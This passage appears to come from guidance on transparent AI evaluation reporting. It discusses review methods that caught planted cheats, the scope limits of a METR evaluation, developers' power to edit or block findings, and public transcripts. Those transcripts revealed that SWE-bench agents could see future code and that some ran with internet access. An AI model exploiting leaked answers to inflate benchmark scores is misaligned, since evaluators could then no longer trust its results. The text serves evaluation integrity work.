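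| Review method | Three language models read every run, and two people read all 60 successes; the automated review caught 18 of 20 planted cheats |
| Excluded runs | 104 runs started; a server fault stopped 4 before the agent had done anything, and none were left out for cheating |

The scope statement should also list what the evaluator didn't try to find out. In its summary of tests of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) names two claims, both about whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and adds that it didn't check compliance with Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment. It also reports that it had 10 business days of access and used five tasks.

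Readers also need to know who could change the report. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information.

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find problems that nobody knew about at the time. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents fix old bugs in real software, and some agents could see later versions of the code in the project's history. Because many transcripts were public, people could measure how much this had affected the scores. CAISI also learned from other groups' transcripts that they had run the same benchmark without internet access, while its own agents had been online. If the tasks have to stay secret,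 evaluators can publish transcripts from a representative sample of them and keep the rest for future tests.
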